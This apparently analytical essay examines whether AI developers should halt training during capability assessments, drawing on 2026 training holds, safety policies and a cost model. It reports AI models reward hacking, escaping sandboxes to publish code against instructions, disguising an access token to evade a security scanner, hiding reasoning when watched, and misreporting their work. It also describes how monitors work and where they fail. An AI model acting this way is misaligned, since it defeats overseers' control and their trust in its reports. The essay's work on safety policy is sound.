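Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to ignore real ones. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, and people decide what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Staff who had seen several alert levels reached without consequence might dismiss the next one too.

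### Intervals and buffers in published policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, applied similar reasoning to compute. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods), and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level of ability. Because this sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval, it left room for training to continue during the tests.

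If a run uses compute at a constant rate and engineers test a checkpoint on day t, the next test falls on day 4t and its result arrives on day 4t + L, where L is the evaluation lag in days. The buffer lasts until day 6t, so it is large enough if L is no more than 2t. With a 21-day lag, this holds for checkpoints saved from about day 11 onwards. The buffer would be much less reliable during RL, when a model can improve a great deal with little extra compute.

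These rules no longer apply. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush elicitation. At 0.5 points a day, the three extra months would lower the alert level by about 45 points, although a separate compute trigger still covered large jumps.

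Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It therefore could not estimate g well enough to check the buffer it had chosen. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it said that numerical forecasts might become necessary.

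Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than any model it has already analysed. These are deadlines for publication, and the rules on Risk Reports include no compute interval or buffer. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody could calculate an alert level from these deadlines. A model that kept training at the example's rate would gain 15 points during the 30 days allowed for the analysis.

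OpenAI also began with a compute rule, calling in its December 2023 draft framework for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In a 90-day run that uses compute at a constant rate, a doubling rule would put the last two tests on days 45 and 90, a gap more than three times the 14 days in the example. Hillebrandt criticised this pattern of lengthening intervals in 2023.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the draft with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In its announcement, it emphasised automated evaluations that it could run more often, because it could now improve models more frequently and sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on compute would miss some of those improvements. OpenAI has since said that it will revise the framework again. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, in addition to its safety reviews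 between stages.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. A February 2025 revision replaced those intervals with an "alert threshold", a score showing that a model might reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round of tests. This threshold corresponds to T − gI, because it allows for progress made before the next tests but not for progress made while waiting for their results. A developer that keeps training during the tests would also have to subtract gL.

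The European Union's code of practice calls for lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers choose the trigger points and can base them on, for example, time, training compute or stage of development. The code gives no general formula for the buffer. If L were four weeks, the minimum the code treats as appropriate for most full evaluations, the alert level in the example would fall from 32.5 to 29.

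### Three days of Mythos Preview training

In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back part of the RL run for Mythos Preview. Staff had seen the model addressing "the reviewer" in its answers and code comments, even when the task had never mentioned a reviewer. Some training environments did mention one in their instructions, and the model had carried the habit over to other tasks. It had also learned to pile disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic treated both habits as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended.

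The company discarded three days of training and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits. It also changed the environments, which would otherwise have given the model the same incentives again. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the habits appeared before or after the restart, so it's hard to judge how well the changes worked.

Three days of training would cost $21.6 million on the illustrative cluster of 100,000 GPUs, though Anthropic has not said how many chips it was using. It lost only three days of training because the signs were visible in the model's ordinary output. If staff had relied on a three-week assessment to find them, the company could have lost at least seven times as much.

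Anthropic had been building tools to catch such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it discovered only late in training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems, ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those environments only after repairing them. Rolling training back a few days would not have fixed these problems, because training would have resumed on the same faulty environments.

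An experiment at Anthropic suggests why the company took reward hacking so seriously. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The original version of the model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment shows that habits learned by cheating on training tasks can spread to much more harmful behaviour. Because the researchers concentrated the faulty environments on purpose, it does not show that three more days of ordinary training would have made Mythos Preview dangerous.

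### Actions that a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores a model's weights, but it can't reverse anything the model did while it was being trained, tested or used inside the company. One example is a long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026. During an internal evaluation, staff gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

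The model found an improved training method, then spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit the method to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited the submission, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same challenge. By then, deleting the model would not have contained the method. The leak seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI could not have contained a leaked browser attack either.

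Earlier models had given up when they faced the same restrictions. The new one was built to work for very long periods, and OpenAI's tests had not captured this kind of persistence. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access token to retrieve other systems' private solutions, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look harmless on its own, so a check on single actions was likely to miss the plan.

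OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the misses minor. In one, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

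Thorough assessments of the model's abilities might not have predicted any of this, since the problem was how the model used those abilities. Developers can't set an alert level for behaviour they haven't thought to test. OpenAI could contain the problem because it had given only a limited group of staff access to the model and was monitoring its use.

### When training scores mislead

During RL, the training software grades every attempt, so scores are constantly available. These scores can lag behind the model's real ability, which matters because a developer may be tempted to use them as the quick test between slow assessments.

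Some of the delay comes from how the software works. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes a choice in RL similar to the one between halting and parallel testing. If the software waits for all attempts to finish before it updates the weights, chips sit idle. If it carries on, the survey explains, some attempts come from an older version of the model. A score that arrives today for a 16-hour task may therefore describe yesterday's weights. At 0.5 points a day, the difference is only about a third of a point.

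Changes in the training tasks can hide a model's improvement. Suppose a model solves 60% of its training tasks. Later it can solve 80% of those tasks, but engineers have replaced half of them with harder ones, of which it solves 20%. Its average training score has fallen to 50% even though the model has improved. Limits on attempts and tools can also lower training scores.

Scores can also overstate progress. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It also describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when Verma expanded the test to 500. Verma used only one or a few GPUs, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier runs, but a large developer can also be misled by relying on reward or a small test. A safer quick test uses a fixed set of tasks that the model never trains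 on, with the same prompts, tools and number of tries for every checkpoint.

### The compute that monitoring uses

Parallel testing leaves an untested model running for weeks, so developers also need to monitor what it does. OpenAI's system starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. These detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.

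Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and models in internal use. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

Monitoring a model's reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intentions, according to OpenAI research reported by The Next Web. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its runs had accidentally included the model's private reasoning in training, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to conceal its thinking. A developer that finds such an error may have to discard training even if the model's behaviour looks normal.

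OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies substantially between workloads. The company has not said what share of its total compute it monitors. In the earlier example of a 100,000-GPU run, monitoring costs $720,000 a day, or about $25 million over the 35 days between saving one assessed checkpoint and getting the result for the next. To recover its cost through saved compute alone, monitoring would have to prevent one 21-day rollback in roughly every six such periods.

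## Holding back training until results arrive

If a developer holds training back until the testers finish, the results apply to the model it will continue training. The developer can pause the whole run, remove only the risky parts of the training, postpone the next, larger run, or schedule the assessment for a point where the run has to pause anyway.

### Stopping the whole run

Engineers stop the run at a checkpoint and give that checkpoint to the testers. Smaller experiments, other models and customer services continue during the hold. The developer ends the hold when the testers report a score below the alert level for halting (43 in the earlier example, where the threshold was 50). Training then resumes from the same checkpoint after a few hours of reloading weights and replacing faulty machines.

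A run can continue after a score above 43, as long as the score is below 50. If the score rises half a point a day, a model that scores 46 can train for another eight days before it reaches 50. The developer can bring the next assessment forward and use those days to prepare safeguards. If the score is 50 or more, the run stays stopped until the safeguards are in place.

The hold lasts as long as the slowest assessment. Suppose the policy covers hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, and the tests take 17, 25 and 20 days respectively. Training pauses for 25 days, and speeding up the hacking tests would not shorten the pause.

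If a developer halts training for 21 days at each assessment, a 90-day run with an assessment every 14 days would have six halts and take 216 days. The developer can avoid most of this delay by testing in parallel with training while scores are low. In the earlier example, parallel testing is safe below a score of 32.5, and the model takes 21 days of training to get from there to 43. If a daily quick test reliably shows when the model passes 32.5, the developer needs to halt for only one or two assessments.

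### Removing the risky parts

RL uses many training environments at once, and engineers can remove some while the rest continue. A developer worried about hacking might remove the tasks that involve attacking software and continue with mathematics, writing and ordinary programming. It can also keep the tasks and take away tools, such as network access. Either way, the cluster stays in use and nobody has to reload the run.

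The tested checkpoint still goes out of date, but more slowly. Suppose the developer removes the hacking tasks during the 21-day assessment, and the hacking score then rises by 0.1 points a day instead of 0.5. The model gains 2.1 points during the lag and another 7 in the 14 days after the tasks return. The alert level is therefore 50 − 9.1 = 40.9, slightly below the 43 for a full halt.

The benefit of a partial hold depends on the model learning to hack mainly from the hacking tasks. If ordinary programming teaches it nearly as much, and the score still rises by 0.4 points a day, the alert level drops to 34.6 and the partial hold achieves little. Testers can check this by running the quick hacking test throughout the hold. If the score keeps climbing at its old rate, the developer has to stop the whole run.

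The environments removed in a partial hold can return one at a time, each after its own review. This makes the hold easy to end in stages, but it can leave some environments out for months.

### Postponing the next scale-up

A developer can let current runs finish and wait to start a larger one until it has evaluation results for its existing models. No training progress is lost, and no checkpoint has to be reloaded. Research on smaller models and RL on older pretrained models continue.

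The weakness of holding back training is that the tests are run on a smaller model than the one the developer is about to train. Suppose the last model scored 30 and the score rises by 8 points for every doubling of compute. A run with four times the compute would reach 46, which is below the threshold. If the true rise is 10 points per doubling, it would reach 50. The hold therefore determines only whether the developer may begin the run, and the developer still has to test during it.

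### Waiting at a natural break

Engineers have to change the training software between pretraining and RL, and often the number of chips too, as with Beam. Pausing at that point for one 21-day assessment would lengthen a 90-day run by 23%.

The developer can shorten the wait by testing a checkpoint from shortly before the break. If pretraining lasts 60 days and the testers start on day 50, the result arrives on day 71 and training pauses for only 11 days. The final pretrained model has had 1.2 times as much compute as the tested checkpoint, so the result should still be close to right.

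The break between pretraining and RL comes just before the period when dangerous abilities may grow fastest. A model that has just finished pretraining has had little practice at long tasks, so testers may have to train it further to see what it could do. A good result can justify starting RL but is weak evidence of what the model will be able to do by the end of it, so the developer needs to test the model again a week or two into RL.

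Other natural breaks come after training ends, before staff start using the model and before customers do. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this an experiment. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev.

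Fourteen days is shorter than the 17-day assessment in the earlier example, so if testing began when training ended, researchers could be using the model three days before the result arrived. Amodei also wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, long enough to finish such an assessment and repeat it at least twice.

### The holds of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these holds on training during the year.

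| Company | When | What it held back | What it required before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April, about a month | Changes to its RL environments | Repairs and a new certificate for each faulty environment |
| Anthropic | Summer, several weeks | Higher-risk RL environments | A real-time monitor, and for some a manual review |
| OpenAI | Summer, two weeks | Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
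| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Larger RL runs for later versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Repairs to its research systems |
| Anthropic | From November, at least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Safer storage of the weights and better alignment |

OpenAI's summer holds followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. After two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It let the large RL run go ahead on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. Restarting in stages lets staff check whether new controls work before the largest run depends on them.

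The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI announced the resumption about three weeks later, on 23 October.

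OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. Some of the weaknesses were in OpenAI's own settings, and others were previously unknown flaws in public software. The company fixed them, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

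Outsiders had only partial evidence that the systems were then safe. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

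Anthropic lifted its partial summer hold in stages. It had already built a monitor for its hacking evaluations that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. During the hold it built a similar monitor for RL, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but Anthropic was still keeping out some high-risk environments until staff could review them by hand, and others until it had an improved version of the monitor.

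Anthropic had set stricter conditions in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security, and work on most new product features stopped. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company has not published the criteria.

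### Anthropic's pretraining delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily, including a delay in pretraining its next generation of models. Anthropic had decided that these models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the full passage on the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. According to the Associated Press, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

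Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up 46% of the lead over an American rival, and a 21-day halt for an assessment uses up 23%. A six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead over a Chinese rival.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay before the essay, telling investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new base model "for more than a month". The blog techtrenches.dev, which reports this, accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin, and that only Anthropic decides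 when the work is good enough.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised another doubt. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using the chips for later training stages, as it would have done anyway, so it would lose little by the delay. A second commenter replied that such a deception would be so blatant that an employee would probably expose it. Neither had evidence. The same facts would fit a real delay that wasted little compute, since a developer postponing a pretraining run would naturally use the chips for RL on its existing models.

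In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the companies are doing useful things but have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

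### Waiting for safeguards or for results

In each hold in the table, the company already believed that its safeguards or environments were inadequate and stopped until it had improved them, rather than to wait for a capability assessment. OpenAI's September pause came closest to waiting for results, because a round of tests had to end before training could resume. But those tests measured how well the research systems contained the agents, not whether a new checkpoint had crossed a threshold.

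OpenAI let its large RL run resume on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company may have known this internally by the 28th, but it described the restart as depending on its new requirements. A bad result on Astra therefore did not rule out continuing to train its successors.

Some of these holds also stopped testing. Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones too. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation of its most capable models as well as training, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer can't use a halt to wait for test results while the security problem that caused it also prevents testing. For example, if a run stops on day 30 and testers aren't allowed to use the model until day 41, a 21-day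 assessment ends on day 62, after the run has waited 32 days.

OpenAI acted on test results when it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas of testing. She said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

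This model was separate from those whose training OpenAI had paused that month. The company hoped to give the same pretrained model more RL and build later models from it, so it kept that expensive part of its work and held back only the finished version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

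OpenAI stopped frontier training twice, for 14 and 11 days, and restarted it each time, which shows that halts are feasible. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described stopping a run, waiting for a capability assessment and then changing course because of the result, so the year's events are weak evidence about whether such a wait is worthwhile. Most of the holds also came after something had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted one response to the summer's pauses: "Next time let's do it proactively". Anthropic's November delay was proactive, but it too was a wait for better safeguards.

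### Coordinated pausing

The fullest early plan for pausing on test results came from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related activities.
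4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but warned that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

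The scheme would make halting less of a competitive disadvantage, but it would add to the lag. Each developer would have to wait for the others to learn of a failure and decide whether their own work was related. Developers would also need to agree on the tests beforehand, which is difficult when changing the scaffold can more than halve a model's score.

Something loosely similar happened in 2026 without an agreement, when information from one company led another to pause part of its training. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox. Anthropic says this prompted it to investigate its own evaluations, where it found the three intrusions it reported on 30 July. It then paused its higher-risk RL environments. But the trigger was an attack on a real company rather than a failed test, and Anthropic alone chose the scope of its pause.

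Anthropic has distinguished between pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, where governments and developers need a process that others can check. In August the company said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the field as soon as possible.

### Promises and their revision

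Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023, the best-known promise by a single developer, was an if-then commitment. If a model reached a given level of capability, Anthropic would delay training or release until certain safeguards were in place. With a promise like this, staff and rivals know in advance what a bad result will lead to. Some early supporters had also hoped it would make regulation easier, because governments could require what companies were already doing.

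Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that outsiders could either trust the company's leaders or not. He acknowledged that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, but he regretted the change because he thought a promise the company would not break lightly had been good for safety.

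All of Anthropic's holds in the table came after it dropped the promise, so the company's leaders were evidently willing to stop some work without being required to. It is harder to tell whether they would have stopped more under the old policy, since Anthropic might have judged its safeguards adequate. The old promise would have mattered most in a case where the company badly wanted to continue, and no such case has become public.

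In June, the blog techtrenches.dev argued that Anthropic would never have to keep another of its pledges, to slow down if every rival did the same, because some rival would always refuse. Anthropic began its November delay without waiting for others, which answers part of that complaint, but it kept the right to decide when the delay ends.

### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September, eight days into its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already rely on such documents. OpenAI says it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

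The proposal would stop training when evidence is missing. It requires a safety case, in which the developer shows why it is safe to continue, whereas an alert level lets training continue unless a test gives a bad result.

How often this would stop a run depends on the contents of the case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the first guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring:

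- Developers should use agents and staff to check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their tests.
- They should track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further training.
- They should hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that it doesn't learn to disguise its thinking.
- They should attack their own sandboxes repeatedly, using checkpoints from frontier runs, and keep records that agents can't alter.
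- They should have a live monitor that can alert the person on call and pause a run automatically.

A developer can prepare most of this before a run begins. It can write the monitoring software, check the training data and set up the records while the previous model is still training, so the documentation need not cause a halt. But the attacks on the sandbox need a recent checkpoint, so they have to wait until the run is under way. OpenAI fitted its exercise into an 11-day pause. If every new checkpoint required another 11-day halt, a run with two such checks would take 22 days longer.

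The guidelines apply only to RL, and OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. By 18 November, it listed them among the processes it had already introduced and said its new requirements were slowing releases. It had not published a completed case for a particular run.

OpenAI extended the idea on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed common standards for all leading developers. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, they want the evidence to focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

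They suggest defining the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer can measure perplexity within minutes during pretraining, and so can stop a run before it passes a limit. However, InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore control pretraining fairly well but miss much of the progress made in RL. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which would bring back some of the delay.

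### Does a lone pause only help rivals?

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, and he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument about rivals with numbers. In his example, a developer believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping permanently would give the other company the lead and lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. By this reasoning, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone.

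With the same numbers, the answer is different for a short halt. Suppose the developer is certain to finish first if it doesn't halt, and that halting raises its own chance of a good outcome from 80% to 85%. If the halt lets a rival finish first with probability q, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.85 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q, which is above 80% if q is below 20%. If the halt raises the developer's own chance by only one point, q has to be below about 5%. A three-week wait for test results could therefore be worthwhile for a developer with a lead of several months, if it learns something useful in that time.

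The calculation depends on the developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and every developer may believe this about itself. If they all do, each will refuse to stop, even though all of them would be better off stopping together. If they did stop together, q would stay close to zero, and any improvement in safety would justify the wait. The blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. He also argues that the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei allows for and could manage the remaining risk.

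Another reply is that a developer's example can influence its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and he concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

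The developer's position in the market matters too. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic could hold back its next top models until the end of the year because its newest one was already ahead. The hold would end early if OpenAI or anyone else caught up. This condition limits how much a developer can lose by pausing, but only if it can resume quickly.

Evidence on how much the pauses hurt the companies is mixed. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Investors seemed less worried about the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to the Associated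 Press, but techtrenches.dev notes that a major share index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise can't be credited to the delay.

Competitors that want to share the burden of waiting still face the antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett raised. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also described checkpoints under which a model that reached a set capability level could not advance until its developer had evidence of specific safety properties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, and thezvi reports that its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

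## Deciding whether to continue or halt

To decide whether to halt a run or keep training during the assessment, a developer needs to know its evaluation lag (L), cluster cost per day (C), redeployment share (r) and delay cost per day (D). It also needs p, the chance that the result forces a rollback, and U, the expected harm during the lag that a rollback can't undo, such as an attack on another company's systems.

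### The decision rule

If the developer halts, it pays for the unused part of the cluster and for the delay, whatever the result turns out to be:

cost of halting = L × [C(1 − r) + D]

If it continues, a good result costs it nothing. A result that forces a rollback throws away L days of training and makes the model L days late, which costs L(C + D). Adding the harm gives:

expected cost of continuing = p × L × (C + D) + U

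Halting is the cheaper course when U is larger than the difference between the two:

halt if U > L × [C(1 − r − p) + D(1 − p)]

The right-hand side is the break-even harm. It leaves out the cost of restarting, which is small for a halt of a week or more.

The rule counts L days of lost training even though a rollback may go back further. If the tested checkpoint had crossed the threshold, the developer has to return to the last checkpoint with a good result, perhaps 14 days older. It would lose those 14 days even if it had halted, so continuing adds only L days to the loss.

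Suppose the cluster costs $7.2 million a day, the assessment takes 14 days, r is 0.5 and p is 0.05. If delay costs nothing, halting costs 14 × 7.2 × 0.5 = $50 million. Continuing carries a 5% chance of wasting $101 million, an expected loss of $5 million, so the break-even harm is $45 million. If each day of delay costs another $10 million, halting costs $190 million, the expected cost of a rollback rises to $12 million, and the break-even harm rises to $178 million.

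The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Break-even harm if D = 0 | Break-even harm if D = $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45 million | $178 million |
| C = $14.9 million | $94 million | $227 million |
| L = 7 days | $23 million | $89 million |
| L = 28 days | $91 million | $357 million |
| r = 0 | $96 million | $229 million |
| r = 0.9 | $5 million | $138 million |
| p = 0.25 | $25 million | $130 million |
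| p = 0.5 | $0 | $70 million |

At $10 million a day, delay accounts for three-quarters of the break-even harm. A developer can estimate D only as a range, so it should calculate the break-even harm at both ends of that range. If it thinks U is below $45 million or above $178 million, the choice is the same at either end. Between those figures, the choice depends on D.

The break-even rises in proportion to L, but U rises faster, because the model keeps improving and the later days of a lag are more dangerous than the early ones. If the daily harm were constant, doubling the lag would double both, and the length of the lag wouldn't affect the choice. If the daily harm grows steadily from zero, doubling the lag doubles the break-even but quadruples U. A long lag therefore favours halting, and a developer that wants to keep training has a strong reason to shorten its assessments.

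### When halting can make sense

If a rollback undoes everything and the developer has no other use for the chips, U and r are both zero. Halting then costs L(C + D) for certain, while continuing costs that much only if the result is bad. Continuing therefore never costs more than halting, and it costs less if the result is good.

A developer therefore needs some other reason to halt, usually harm during training. Even without harm, a halt can pay for itself if the chips have good alternative work and a rollback is fairly likely. When delay costs nothing, this happens once p exceeds 1 − r, which is 10% if r is 0.9. With D at $10 million and the same r, p would have to exceed 62%, so redeploying the chips justifies a halt only when delay costs the developer little.

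Redeployment can also undo the benefit of halting. If the freed chips go to another frontier RL run, the developer recovers most of their value but moves the danger to that run. How much progress continues during a hold is disputed. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would offset some of Anthropic's pretraining delay, but far from all of it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks it offsets nearly all of it. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports a forecasting model in which the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate. In the same forecasting model, the 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would do more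 if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

If training will resume whatever the testers find, a halt only postpones the same harm by L days, so U should include only harm that the wait would prevent. A halt can still be useful if the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards. It should then last as long as the improvements take, which may be more or less than L. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, making a similar point about the August pause. She argues that pacing means allowing enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, rather than a fixed delay.

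A developer can check whether a halt is worthwhile by writing down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing after every result, it should keep training or find a better test. Some tests provide little information. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice non-profit that makes podcasts about AI risk, says that about half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By its account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI had concluded that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, so its own tests did affect the terms of the release.

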